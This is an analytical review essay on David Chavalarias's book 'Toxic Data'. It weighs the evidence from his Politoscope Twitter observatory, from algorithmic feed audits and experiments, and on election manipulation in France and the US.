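# David Chavalarias's "Toxic Data": argument, evidence and reception

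## The book, its author and its reception in France

*Toxic Data. Comment les réseaux manipulent nos opinions* ("How networks manipulate our opinions") is a book by the French mathematician David Chavalarias about social media's effect on politics. Flammarion published it in March 2022, a few weeks before that year's presidential election. Chavalarias argues that platforms such as Facebook and Twitter (now X) make money by selling influence over their users, and that democracy cannot last alongside such a business. Much of his evidence comes from the Politoscope, an observatory of French political Twitter that his institute ran from 2016 to 2023.

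Chavalarias, born in 1975, trained at the École normale supérieure de Cachan and holds the agrégation, a competitive teaching qualification, in mathematics. According to *David Chavalarias, Toxic Data* (Aboulazm, 2023), a text for a round table on the book at a Moroccan university, he then joined a centre for applied epistemology at the École polytechnique and used large amounts of web data to study how opinions and groups form. He is a research director at the CNRS, the French national research agency. He also heads the Institut des systèmes complexes de Paris Île-de-France (ISC-PIF), a CNRS unit that dates from 2005, according to a report on online manipulation around the French elections (CheckFirst, 2022). Complex systems are systems, such as markets or electorates, whose overall behaviour results from many local interactions.

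He has also become something of a campaigner. He published a book on Elon Musk in 2025 and helped to launch HelloQuitteX, an initiative for people who want to leave X without losing their contacts. Because he built the instrument, interprets its output and campaigns on the results, there is good reason to find out how the instrument works, though combining these roles is not in itself an objection to his work.

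The book has stayed in print longer than most election-year essays. The pocket edition of Chavalarias's *Toxic data* (March 2023) includes a glossary, appendices and 16 pages of plates. Flammarion reprinted it in 2025.

### The argument in five premises

Chavalarias argues that Big Tech's present economic model, the commodification of social influence, is incompatible with the survival of our democracies (p. 13 of the 2025 printing, quoted in Schuh's 2026 review, *Les réseaux sociaux, incompatibles avec la démocratie ?*). He bases this on five premises, the last of which depends on French voting rules. In a presidential election each voter picks one candidate, and if nobody wins more than half of the votes, the top two go to a second round two weeks later. When many candidates run, about a fifth of the votes can be enough to reach the second round, as it was for Marine Le Pen in 2017 with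 21.30%.

1. Platforms sell influence. Their advertising business depends on a capacity to shape what users want and think, Chavalarias said in Droits & Libertés' *Réseaux sociaux* (2026), an interview with the magazine of the French human rights league. Advertisers first used it to sell consumer goods; parties and some states now use it to sell opinions.
2. They therefore rank posts by engagement (clicks, comments, shares), which favours negative and divisive content. Chavalarias calls the resulting overexposure algorithmic negativity bias.
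3. This changes opinions and groups. Undecided people look at what others think, and the software keeps showing them people who think alike, until some groups hear little else.
4. Political movements and foreign states exploit the arrangement. In 2017, Chavalarias told CNRS News, in *How social networks manipulate public opinion* (2022), foreigners, presumably from the American far right, wrote messages in the language of François Fillon's or Jean-Luc Mélenchon's supporters to attack other candidates.
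5. Institutions such as the two-round vote turn small shifts into changes of power. If enough voters abstain in the second round, a candidate whom most of the country rejects could win.

The first two premises concern how companies make money and sort posts, and an observatory that collects tweets from outside can provide only a little evidence about them. The argument depends most on the third. If ranking by engagement did not change opinions, the customers in premise 4 would be paying for very little, and the electoral system in premise 5 would have no shift to magnify. The fifth premise applies only to some electoral systems, so a reader in a country with proportional representation could accept the other four and still expect a milder outcome.

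CNRS News quantified the fifth premise by noting that a tenth of French Twitter users is 900,000 people, more than the margin by which Le Pen beat either Mélenchon or Fillon to the second round in 2017. The arithmetic is right and shows how close the first round was, but it is not evidence that anyone has ever changed the minds of a tenth of Twitter's users, or that those users would all have moved in the same direction.

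Chavalarias also gives a more theoretical reason, the Von Foerster–Dupuy conjecture. According to this conjecture, the more people influence one another, the less they can predict where the group is heading, and the better an outside observer with all the data can predict it. The book also proposes 18 measures, including a different way of voting.

### How the Politoscope works

The Politoscope collected tweets by and about a list of political figures, along with tweets containing certain political keywords. In early 2022 the list included about 3,000 elected politicians and party officials, and the Politoscope collected between 500,000 and 2 million tweets a day. Achitouv and Chavalarias (2025) put the number of political figures at about 3,700 in *Unveiling Political Influence Through Social Media*.

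Gaumont, Panahi and Chavalarias (2018) used retweets, which pass on someone else's message unchanged, to turn this stream into a political map. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* describes the method as applied to the 2017 election. Each account is a point. Two accounts share a link if either has retweeted the other, and the link's weight is the number of retweets in both directions. The team discarded links with fewer than three retweets in two weeks, which left roughly the strongest tenth. The Louvain algorithm, a standard clustering method, then divided the remaining accounts into groups whose members retweet one another much more than anyone else. These groups are the political communities, each named after the leading politicians in it.

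Every day, the observatory repeated the calculation on retweets from roughly the previous two weeks (15 days, in the later description). A single day of data would have given an almost empty graph, while several months would have blurred every realignment. The method ignores the text of the tweets, so it works in any language and does not try to identify irony. It relies on the assumption that someone who repeatedly retweets the same politician broadly agrees with them, which seems reasonable, though much less so for a single retweet.

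The method sorted activists well. The team read the profiles of several thousand accounts and kept those that openly declared support for a party. When the program assigned one of these accounts to a community, the assignment matched the profile in more than 93% of cases, but the program found only about 63% of the declared supporters. People who put a party in their profile are also probably easier to classify than everyone else, as Gaumont and colleagues acknowledge. The method detected changes quickly. When President François Hollande announced in December 2016 that he would not stand again, Emmanuel Macron's community grew from 472 accounts to 749 in the week of the announcement and 1,479 the week after.

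Most accounts never appear in a community, and the team calls these "the sea". In its announcement of the results, CNRS (2018) reports that in 2017 the sea held about 2 million of the 2.4 million accounts and produced 43% of the tweets. CNRS also concedes that the study cannot distinguish between official party accounts, activists, and trolls who mix with a community to influence it. This gap is awkward for a book about manipulation, because the foreigners of premise 4 were imitating the same communities that the map shows.

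### The map of autumn 2021 and the vote of April 2022

Two far-right communities dominated the Politoscope's map for 1 October 2021 to 16 January 2022. The larger, at 29.39%, had formed around Florian Philippot, once Le Pen's deputy and by then a leader of the protests against Covid restrictions. The other, at 20.15%, had formed around Éric Zemmour, a journalist and polemicist with several convictions for inciting racial hatred. In its caption, CNRS Images (2022) adds that both had barely existed before the pandemic, that Macron's community was isolated and that the one around Le Pen's party was cramped. It does not specify whether the percentages are shares of accounts, tweets or something else.

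Three months later, Philippot was not on the ballot. Zemmour took 7% of the first-round vote, and Macron and Le Pen advanced to the runoff. In *Amplification de voix d'extrême-droite* (2022), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue of Zemmour's online campaign, Fourel and Gatewood describe a deep gap between his visibility and his support at the polls. Some of that gap may be a real loss of support, since he was still polling at 14% in January. But the polls cannot explain why the two finalists' communities looked so weak.

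The 2017 data support the same conclusion. The table compares the size of six communities between February and April 2017, as Gaumont and colleagues counted them, with the first-round result.

| Candidate | Accounts in the community | Tweets | First-round vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron | 24,803 | 3.64 million | 24.01% |
| Le Pen | 18,438 | 3.69 million | 21.30% |
| Fillon | 18,264 | 5.03 million | 20.01% |
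| Mélenchon | 22,118 | 3.11 million | 19.58% |
| Hamon | 18,950 | 1.83 million | 6.36% |
| Asselineau | 6,597 | 0.71 million | 0.92% |

The largest Twitter community belonged to the winner and the smallest to the candidate with the fewest votes, so community size and votes were somewhat related. But nobody could have predicted the result from the map. The Socialist Benoît Hamon had slightly more accounts behind him than Le Pen but less than a third of her vote, and Fillon came third although his community tweeted the most by a wide margin. In their 2018 paper, the Politoscope's founders call the prediction of voting intentions "problematic", in part because Twitter users are not a fair sample of the population.

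A Politoscope map shows who repeatedly passes on whose messages among the most active political accounts, and how the resulting groups form, merge and break up. It detected a real shift in late 2021, when a good part of Le Pen's party moved to Zemmour's community. It does not count supporters or show whether anyone outside the communities changed their mind.

How accounts are selected also affects what a map shows. *A network map of Twitter during the 2022 French presidential election* (Jacomy et al., 2022) describes a different map, which *Le Monde* printed just before the vote. Jacomy's team started with tweets from 3 to 21 March that named a candidate, counted mentions as well as retweets, and kept about 30,000 accounts that each had ties to at least four others. A mention can be an insult, so a link on that map does not necessarily indicate agreement. Philippot was not a candidate, so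 his followers could appear only if they tweeted about someone who was. The team also removed the English-speaking clusters, whereas the 2017 Politoscope map had kept a group of English-speaking nationalists next to Le Pen's community. Neither choice is a mistake, but the phrase "dominates the landscape" has a different meaning under each.

Chavalarias could reply to the Zemmour example that the book, in a passage Schuh quotes, claims loud communities lead politicians and the public to frame political questions more often in the far right's terms, not that they win elections directly. A candidate could have that effect and still finish with 7%. I think the reply works as a defence of the thesis, but supporting it would require evidence of what people believed and talked about before and after, which a retweet map does not record.

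### Reviews, interviews and an endorsement

Most of the traceable coverage is interviews in which Chavalarias explains his own argument. CNRS News, which belongs to his employer, ran one on 24 March 2022, and Droits & Libertés ran another in April 2026. A search of *Le Monde*, France Inter and France Culture found no review from 2022, though *Libération*, *Télérama* or *L'Obs* may have run one. This is too little evidence to tell whether the French press liked, disliked or ignored the book.

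The cover of the paperback carries an endorsement by Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who sat in the National Assembly until 2022. In it, he promises that the book will explain why Big Tech threatens democracy and how to resist it. The endorsement is good publicity, but it does not assess the book's evidence.

That leaves one full review, by Schuh, a professor of French literature at Paris Nanterre who works on artificial intelligence in visual culture. It appeared in the online journal *Métropolitiques* on 1 June 2026, more than four years after the book's first edition. Schuh finds the book a documented and well-argued synthesis, and spends most of the review explaining and extending its account. He has reservations about the claim that online groups form mainly through value homophily, the tendency to associate with people who share one's opinions. He points out that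 class, age and occupation still sort people, and that social life also happens offline. He also wishes the book had discussed owners who use their own platforms for political ends, as Musk has done with X.

Schuh's main objection is that the analysis relies largely on Twitter, which many journalists but relatively few other people use. He suggests that some of the hypotheses may hold only there. The figures above support his objection, at least to inferring the country's opinion from the activity of communities. Between August 2016 and May 2017, the Politoscope placed nearly 190,000 accounts in a community, while France had a population of 66.9 million. The objection is weaker against the premises about the platforms' business, which do not depend on a representative sample of voters.

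Schuh also objects that the book does not examine how social networks interact with other media. The Politoscope's own records support this objection. In April 2017 the far-left candidate Philippe Poutou attacked Fillon and Le Pen in a televised debate, which caused his Twitter community to grow from almost nothing to more than 13,000 accounts. He won 1.09% of the vote. Media coverage may also help explain Zemmour's 20.15%, because the French media mentioned him 4,167 times in September 2021 alone, the month before the map begins.

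In 2026, when Droits & Libertés asked about traditional media, Chavalarias said that social networks "ne font pas tout" (do not do everything) and that the strongest effects come from the two together. He described a false story that starts online, gains respectability when a newspaper or channel picks it up, and returns to the networks to reach communities it could not have reached before. This account is plausible, and in giving it Chavalarias concedes most of what Schuh wanted. If the effect depends on networks and traditional media together, data from Twitter alone cannot show how much of it is due to Twitter.

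The last objection is that the research is hard to repeat because X has closed free access to its data. This is true for new elections, and the loss of access stopped others from building a second Politoscope to check the first. Other researchers can at least rerun the 2017 part of the analysis, because Gaumont and colleagues released anonymised data with their paper.

The sociologist Dominique Cardon argued in 2019, before the book came out, that research on false news follows how stories spread and neglects how people receive them. His criticism also applies to the book. Chavalarias partly accepts it. He told Droits & Libertés that most false stories hardly spread, and that his own team had found barely 5,000 tweets linking to listed false stories among the 60 million it collected for 2017. In his view, the real influence comes from the opinions, slanted statements and speculation that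 make up most of what platforms promote or demote, and that can leave a reader disliking a politician long after forgetting why.

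## Whether ranking by engagement changes opinions

The third premise combines the claim that ranking changes what users see with the claim that seeing different things changes what they believe. Researchers can check the first by comparing feeds, but to check the second they have to ask users what they believe.

### From shared opinions to filter bubbles

Chavalarias starts from value homophily, the grouping of like-minded people. In a passage that Schuh quotes (p. 44 of the 2025 printing), he asks whether Twitter makes people's views converge or only makes existing agreement visible. A retweet map cannot show which is true, so the argument for convergence has to depend on what the software does.

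In the book, Chavalarias identifies the launch of Facebook's news feed in 2006 as the point when selection by software began to replace chronological order. Twitter made the same change in 2016, according to *Les algorithmes des plateformes*, a guide from Enssib, the French national library school. Facebook changed its criterion in 2018. Chavalarias told CNRS News that the software had mainly favoured content on which people spent time, and then began to favour engagement. His source is Frances Haugen, the whistle-blower who exposed Facebook's internal documents in 2021. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) cites press reports of the leak that Facebook's own researchers found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage after the change.

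Callum Shaw tested the effect of the update with data that Meta, Facebook's parent company, provided to researchers. He found that the update increased homophily in users' networks and made the news that spread on the platform more divisive. This is good evidence that the update affected what circulated, but it doesn't show that people's opinions changed, because people often share articles that confirm what they already think.

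The book describes two processes inside a selected feed. The first is reinforcement, in which a user who liked one video gets more like it. The second is what Chavalarias calls algorithmic contagion, in which the software also offers the video to that user's contacts. Contagion depends on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, because contacts who resemble the user are likely to enjoy the same things. Together the two processes produce a filter bubble, a view of the world narrowed by software that selects content based on past preferences.

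An echo chamber is a group of people who mostly hear one another and come to think alike, and it can form without any software. Someone who follows only supporters of one party on a chronological feed is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble. Chavalarias tends to merge the two. In Droits & Libertés he described echo chambers as communities in which a recommender system artificially reinforces members' view of the world. The distinction matters in practice because turning off the ranking removes the filter bubble but leaves the user following the same accounts.

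One of his examples also suggests that bubbles may be less common than the book implies. He told CNRS News that, according to Haugen's revelations, Facebook had steered more than 80% of Covid disinformation to fewer than 4% of its users. That is alarming for those users, but everyone else received less than a fifth of the material.

### How a small bias can grow

In algorithmic negativity bias, ranking by engagement amplifies people's well-known tendency to pay more attention to bad news. The table shows a simple calculation with invented numbers, in which 20% of posts in the first feed are negative and a negative post draws 1.5 times as many reactions as any other post. Negative posts' share of each new feed equals their share of reactions to the previous one.

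| Toy calculation, per 100 posts | Negative posts | Reactions to negative posts | Reactions to other posts | Negative share of reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feed | 20 | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| Second feed | 27 | 41 | 73 | 36% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of negative to other posts by 1.5, so after ten rounds about 94% of the feed would be negative. This result depends on the last assumption, that every feed copies the reactions to the previous feed. Under that rule, any multiplier above 1 would eventually fill the feed with negative posts. If the software instead drew on new posts each day, 20% of them negative, the negative share of the feed would reach 27% and stay there.

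The loop works in practice only if users respond to the rewards by writing more negative posts. The leaked Facebook documents suggest that some did. Chavalarias and colleagues also cite a rise in the share of French political tweets that were negative, from 31% in 2012 to more than 50% in 2022. But Twitter did not rank tweets for the first four of those years, and the decade included a pandemic and several bitter elections, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from ranking.

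### The simulation

After the book appeared, its author tested this mechanism in a computer model, which Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2024) published as *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?* in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. The 2023 preprint describes the design. The team calibrated simulated users, or agents, on French political Twitter in autumn 2021, using the Politoscope's data. Each day an agent posts messages and scrolls through a feed of messages from the accounts it follows. It stops more readily at negative ones. The chance that it shares a message falls roughly exponentially with the distance between its own opinion and the author's. After sharing, it moves part of the way towards the author:

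new opinion = old opinion + λ × (author's opinion − old opinion)

Here λ measures how easily that agent is influenced. The agents also unfollow accounts they disagree with too often and follow friends of friends instead.

The team compared chronological order with three recommender systems that predict which messages an agent will share. One used only the sentiment of messages, another used their popularity and the agent's past interactions with the author, and the third used all of these. The sentiment-only system produced the most overexposure, with agents seeing on average 26% more negative content than under chronological order. In the toy calculation, that would be a rise from 20% to about 25%, less than one round of the loop.

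On the real network, the systems that used popularity split opinion into more distinct groups, but the sentiment-only system left it no more divided than chronological order did. Negativity and polarisation therefore had partly different causes in the model, although the book attributes them to the same mechanism. In a second set of runs, starting from an artificial network of 25,000 agents, those who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the most influential 1% as in the whole population. Negative agents also had an advantage under chronological order, because agents still preferred to read their messages.

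The abstract's more striking figure, overexposure of up to 300% for some users, is weak evidence against ranking because extreme cases were about as common under chronological order. The preprint's chart cuts off at 3.5 times the negativity of the accounts followed. About 3.1% of agents were beyond that point under chronological order, compared with 2.6% to 3.6% under the three recommender systems.

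Chavalarias and colleagues conclude that maximising engagement "necessarily" leads to overexposure to negative content and to polarisation. In their model, the overexposure occurs as soon as agents have any negativity bias, which is roughly what one would expect from the rules. The model cannot show that reading changes minds, because the team assumed that it does, and that an agent's opinion moves only when it retweets somebody. The team had also inferred real users' opinions from their retweets.

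### What audits of the real feed found

The book also reports political bias on p. 88 of the 2025 printing, saying that in 2020 Twitter amplified the audience of messages from Les Républicains, the main party of the traditional right, more than 2.5 times compared with neutral distribution. The figure evidently comes from a study by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues at Twitter, which compared the ranked feed with the chronological one in a multi-year experiment on nearly two million users. The highest amplification that *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) cites from the study is 153.1%, or 2.53 times the chronological level.

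That number measures the party's gain over chronological order, not its advantage over its rivals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that the Twitter study consistently reported amplification above 100%, so ranking at least doubled the audience of the others too. If this holds for every French party, ranking increased Les Républicains' audience by at most about 27% relative to that of the least amplified party. Chronological order is not neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most often.

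Chavalarias's team audited the feed in early 2023. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the tweets on their screens, and the team compared these with the tweets published by the accounts the volunteers followed. The main analysis covered 463 participants. Toxic tweets (insults, threats and obscenities) made up about 2.2% of what those accounts published, and their share of the feed was 48.7% higher, or roughly 3.3%. The share of negative tweets was only 5.8% higher in the feed. This is the nearest real counterpart to the simulation's 26% and is less than a quarter as large, although the two measurements used different classifiers and samples of tweets.

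The audit gave mixed support to the idea of filter bubbles. For far-left participants, Twitter gave 21.8% more exposure to the far-left accounts they followed. For the 33 centre-right participants, it reduced the share of like-minded accounts by 23.8% and raised the share of accounts further to the right by 88%. Tweets from accounts that participants did not follow, about 37% of the feed, were more politically varied than tweets from accounts they followed. Twitter also sharply reduced the visibility of tweets with the highest reply rates, which a system that only maximised engagement would be unlikely to do. The participants were volunteers who used Twitter on a desktop computer, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

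Engagement is also a poor guide to what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues ran an experiment with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Participants preferred the political tweets in a chronological feed to those selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking. This weakens the defence that platforms merely give users what they ask for.

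Bouchaud, who worked on the simulation and the browser audit, then examined with Ramaciotti how much the design of such audits affects their results. They trained a program on volunteers' likes and retweets and used it to build feeds for 6,363 French accounts. They found that the results of audits with fake accounts depend on how many accounts each one follows and how far it scrolls. Fake accounts that follow 10 to 100 others would see chronological tweets with a median age of nearly three hours, compared with about 47 minutes for a realistic population.

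Their other criticism applies directly to the book's figure of 2.5. Averaged over all users, engagement ranking in their simulation favoured the right, and it showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 69.6% more often than chronological order did. When they divided users by political leaning, they found that most of this pattern came from showing people more content they agreed with. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from Communist members and 30.8% fewer from Macron's party. A platform can therefore appear to favour one side because of who uses it and what they like. The exception was that far-left users also saw more of some far-right politicians, apparently because both groups are hostile to elites.

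This criticism does not refute the evidence from X under Musk. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 fake accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting just after polling began in the US presidential election. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, each with a fixed age, background and political outlook. It read each post and then liked it, followed the author, read the replies or moved on. Every account used both the algorithmic feed, "For You", and the chronological one, "Following", and the team collected more than 200,000 observations.

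Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the algorithmic feed, and polarising posts were 32.3% more common. Right-leaning posts gained 23.3%, while left-leaning posts showed no clear change. Morosini and colleagues also divided the accounts by leaning, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recommend, and right-leaning posts still had the advantage, gaining 22.3% among left-leaning accounts and 24.5% among right-leaning ones. Left-leaning posts lost 17% among right-leaning accounts and gained nothing among left-leaning ones.

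Only the right-leaning accounts saw something like a filter bubble. The algorithm showed the left-leaning accounts more opposing content and 80.3% more toxic content, which fits provocation better than isolation. But all the accounts were new and had chosen whom to follow from X's suggestions, so X had influenced even the chronological feed. The "For You" feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of these posts from the effect of ranking. Because language models played the voters, the audit measures only exposure and cannot show whether the feed changes how people vote.

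### From seeing to believing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. On its face, this result is a serious problem for the book.

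Everyone in the experiment, though, had already spent years with the algorithm, so turning it off could not show what turning it on had done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the effects of both in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). They recruited active US users of X in July 2023, 76% of whom were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% reported that they had mostly or always kept to the assigned feed.

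The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and those in the right column are not.

| Outcome | Moved to the algorithmic feed | Moved to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
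| Does not view President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved opinion in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. That is a small effect for one person, but not a negligible one for seven weeks on a single website. People who had already been using the algorithm kept their opinions when it was switched off. Nobody in the experiment went through both changes, so it did not directly test whether switching the algorithm off reverses the shift.

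Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, some users followed those activists, and a chronological feed then kept showing their posts. This illustrates the difference between a filter bubble, which the algorithm creates, and an echo chamber, which users create by choosing whom to follow. It could also reconcile the result with the Meta experiment, but other explanations are possible. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture, and X in 2023 was a different platform from Facebook in 2020.

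The result supports Chavalarias's claim about opinions more than his claim about polarisation. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X that offers some evidence that hostile posts lead to hostile feelings. Researchers moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed, which changed users' feelings towards the other party. This shows the effect a feed can have when researchers design it for that purpose. All these experiments took place in the United States, and none tested French voters.

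In April 2026, Chavalarias cited the *Nature* result, telling Droits & Libertés that seven weeks of exposure to X's recommendation algorithms had raised users' anti-Zelensky sentiment by 7.4% on average. The share of people without a positive view of Zelensky was 33.4% among those who stayed on the chronological feed and 40.9% among those who moved to the algorithmic one. The difference is 7.4 percentage points after rounding, not 7.4%. This is a relative increase of about 22%, so his figure understates the effect. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8 to 13 points.

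He also applied the figure too widely. It describes only people who had been using the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample. Among those who already had the algorithm and kept it, 41% lacked a positive view of Zelensky, almost exactly the same share as among the newcomers after seven weeks. This is consistent with the algorithm having already had a lasting effect on long-time users, but the experiment did not observe them before they first used it.

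## Manipulation by political movements, foreign states and platform owners

Ranking by engagement affects what people read even if nobody exploits it. Chavalarias's fourth premise is that political movements and foreign states do exploit it, which he calls manipulation. In the cases he describes, somebody deceives voters about the facts, about who is speaking or about how many people agree, or publishes an accusation too late for anyone to check it. In ordinary campaigning, by contrast, a candidate attacks a rival openly and the rival can answer. Manipulation doesn't require false news, since a leaked email can be genuine and a thousand fake accounts can post an opinion.

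Targeted advertising is a borderline case of manipulation. The buyer may be a legal political party spending its own money, but Chavalarias told Droits & Libertés that the party can tell one group the opposite of what it tells another without anyone noticing. Schuh adds that a campaign can test its messages on part of the public before launching them.

### The operations of 2017

Chavalarias told CNRS News that his team saw three types of manipulation during the 2017 presidential campaign. The most conventional was disinformation, usually meant to discredit a candidate. The team found few known false stories on Twitter, but its count left out any that fact-checkers had not listed.

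Another type was the last-minute leak. On 5 May 2017, two days before the runoff between Macron and Le Pen, anonymous users published thousands of emails and documents stolen from Macron's campaign, known as the Macron Leaks. Chavalarias explained that such a leak depends on timing, because people have to vote before anyone can verify the accusations. French law left even less time for a reply, since candidates must stop campaigning at midnight on the Friday before a vote. Macron won with 66.1%. The leak may have lost him some votes, but Le Pen would have won only if about a quarter of his voters had switched to her.

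The remaining type, posting many biased messages under false identities, is the most relevant to the book's argument. Members of the alt-right, a loose American far-right movement that developed on internet forums, prepared memes (captioned images made for copying) for French voters. According to Schuh's summary of the book, they addressed Fillon's supporters about Islam and immigration and Mélenchon's about Europe and finance, and they linked Macron to the unpopular President Hollande. They wanted people to abstain or change their vote at the last moment. They shared templates and advice, which let them produce memes quickly.

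Chavalarias's team followed these people on 4chan, an anonymous American message board. Their discussions there are good evidence that a campaign existed, but weaker evidence about who wrote particular tweets. Chavalarias says only that members of the American far right "presumably" wrote them. The discussions also cannot show how many French voters saw the messages. Of the three candidates he names as targets, Macron came first and Mélenchon rose strongly in the polls during the last weeks. Only Hamon did badly, and he was losing voters to the other two.

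### How astroturfing works

Astroturfing, the faking of popular support by multiplying messages or accounts, influences both people and recommender systems. An undecided user who sees a hundred accounts endorse a claim may take them as a sign of what others think. The recommender system counts those endorsements as engagement and shows the post to people outside the original circle, some of whom react sincerely, so the organisers have to fake only the first reactions.

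Hijacking a popular hashtag (a searchable keyword that groups posts on one subject) takes even less work. Manipulators add the hashtag to their own posts so that people following the subject see those posts. Schuh also describes fake accounts that operators prepare weeks in advance by posting on fashionable topics. By the time bots (automated accounts) start posting in bulk, the recommender system already treats the fake accounts as established.

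These methods cost almost nothing, which does not fit easily with Chavalarias's first premise, that platforms sell influence. Someone who posts memes under a hijacked hashtag pays the platform nothing to use a system it built for advertisers. A ban on political advertising would therefore not stop astroturfing, and France already prohibits paid political advertising in the six months before an election.

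Astroturfing can also distort the Politoscope's map, because members of a coordinated team retweet one another and so look like a political community. Chavalarias told CNRS News that Zemmour's online community had carried out repeated coordinated actions. Part of that community's large share of the 2021–22 map may therefore reflect organisation rather than a large following.

### "Islamo-gauchisme"

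Manipulators can also succeed by changing what politicians talk about, even if no votes change. In his account of this part of the book, Schuh gives the example of "islamo-gauchisme" ("Islamo-leftism"), a pejorative term for an alleged alliance between the left and Islamists. The term caught on with the wider public only after Gérald Darmanin, then interior minister, gave it official authority by using it in October 2020.

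This sequence fits the book's claim that loud groups can draw politicians into framing questions as the far right does. But Darmanin's decision to use the term seems to have mattered more than anything that happened on Twitter. The scholar Pierre-André Taguieff had already used the term in a 2002 book, before Twitter existed. In the same month as this sequence, an Islamist murdered the schoolteacher Samuel Paty, which would have led French politicians to argue about Islamism anyway. Crediting far-right accounts with the term's success would require evidence that Darmanin took it from them or that their activity made it more attractive to him.

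### Could 900,000 people have decided the election?

The official first-round results from 2017 allow a closer test of the claim that changing the minds of 10% of French Twitter users, or 900,000 people, could be enough. The table's last column is half the gap plus one vote, because each voter who switches from Le Pen to her rival narrows the gap by two votes.

| Candidate | Votes | Gap to Le Pen | Le Pen voters who would have had to switch |
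|---|---|---|---|
| Le Pen | 7,678,491 | – | – |
| Fillon | 7,212,995 | 465,496 | 232,749 |
| Mélenchon | 7,059,951 | 618,540 | 309,271 |

So 900,000 votes would have exceeded the gap between Le Pen and Fillon, but a tenth of Twitter users would include fewer voters than that. Neihouser and Haute (2022), in *Élection présidentielle*, put the number of monthly Twitter users in France at 8 million, compared with 47.9 million registered voters. Some users are too young to vote, some are not French citizens and some abstain. If two-thirds of the 8 million voted, a tenth of those voters would be about 530,000 people, which is still more than the gap.

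The claim also requires nearly all these people to move in the same direction. Suppose that 900,000 voters changed their minds about Fillon, 60% in his favour and 40% against, and that none of them came from or went to Le Pen. He would gain 540,000 votes and lose 360,000, and the net gain of 180,000 would leave him well short of second place.

There is little evidence that a covert campaign can persuade a tenth of a platform's users. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in US general elections had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose. The experiment on X's feed shifted some opinions, but it changed the participants' whole feed, which no outside manipulator can do.

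Few people react even to the candidates' own posts. Neihouser and Haute found that in the first week of January 2022, the likes on Macron's tweets equalled 2.6% of his number of followers, compared with 4.4% for Mélenchon and 1.8% for Le Pen. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because a message can influence someone who never reacts to it, but it suggests that the number of registered users greatly overstates how many people help to spread political messages.

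### Spreading a message and persuading a reader

The 10% claim is also open to Cardon's objection about reception, since a reader may disbelieve a story, laugh at it or already agree with it. Chavalarias told Droits & Libertés that false news can still have serious results when many people believe it. His example is the belief that the Democrats stole the 2020 US election, which led to the attack on the Capitol.

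Chavalarias thinks most influence works through slanted opinions, so the low count of false stories does not necessarily undermine his argument. But this view also makes Cardon's objection harder to avoid. Researchers can list false stories and trace the links to them, but slanted opinions are a normal part of politics, and counting them would not separate manipulation from campaigning. Testing whether such messages have an effect requires measuring what people think before and after reading them, which the Politoscope did not do.

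### Russia's Internet Research Agency

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company whose employees posed as ordinary Americans online before the 2016 US election. Chavalarias told CNRS News that several hundred people there spread false news all day, and that Russia tries to widen the gap between citizens and their governments. According to Schuh, the book describes how the agency used the platforms' targeting tools and exploited repetition bias, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily after seeing it several times.

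Gregory Eady and colleagues studied the agency's tweets in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and linked the answers to data on the tweets these users could have seen. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's accounts, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. Users saw far more political content from American news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to these accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

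These results weaken the argument from repetition. Few people saw the agency's messages repeatedly, and most of those who did probably agreed with them already. The study covers only Twitter, so it does not address the agency's activity on Facebook or Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails. It was also not a randomised experiment, and it could have missed a small effect. Still, it is much better evidence about persuasion than a count of employees or tweets.

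Chavalarias's more recent example is a failed operation. He said that the agency spread a rumour early in the 2022 invasion that the Ukrainian government had fled, and that Ukrainian troops would not have fought so fervently if the ploy had really worked.

### When the owner is the manipulator

A platform's owner can change its recommender system directly, without having to trick it as outsiders do. Schuh considers owners' political use of their platforms a gap in the book. The first edition could hardly have covered the main example, because Musk bought Twitter seven months after the book appeared. Chavalarias did come close to the subject in a passage that Schuh quotes, where he argues that China had learned from Big Tech how to dominate the world's information space, by offering free and entertaining social networks such as TikTok.

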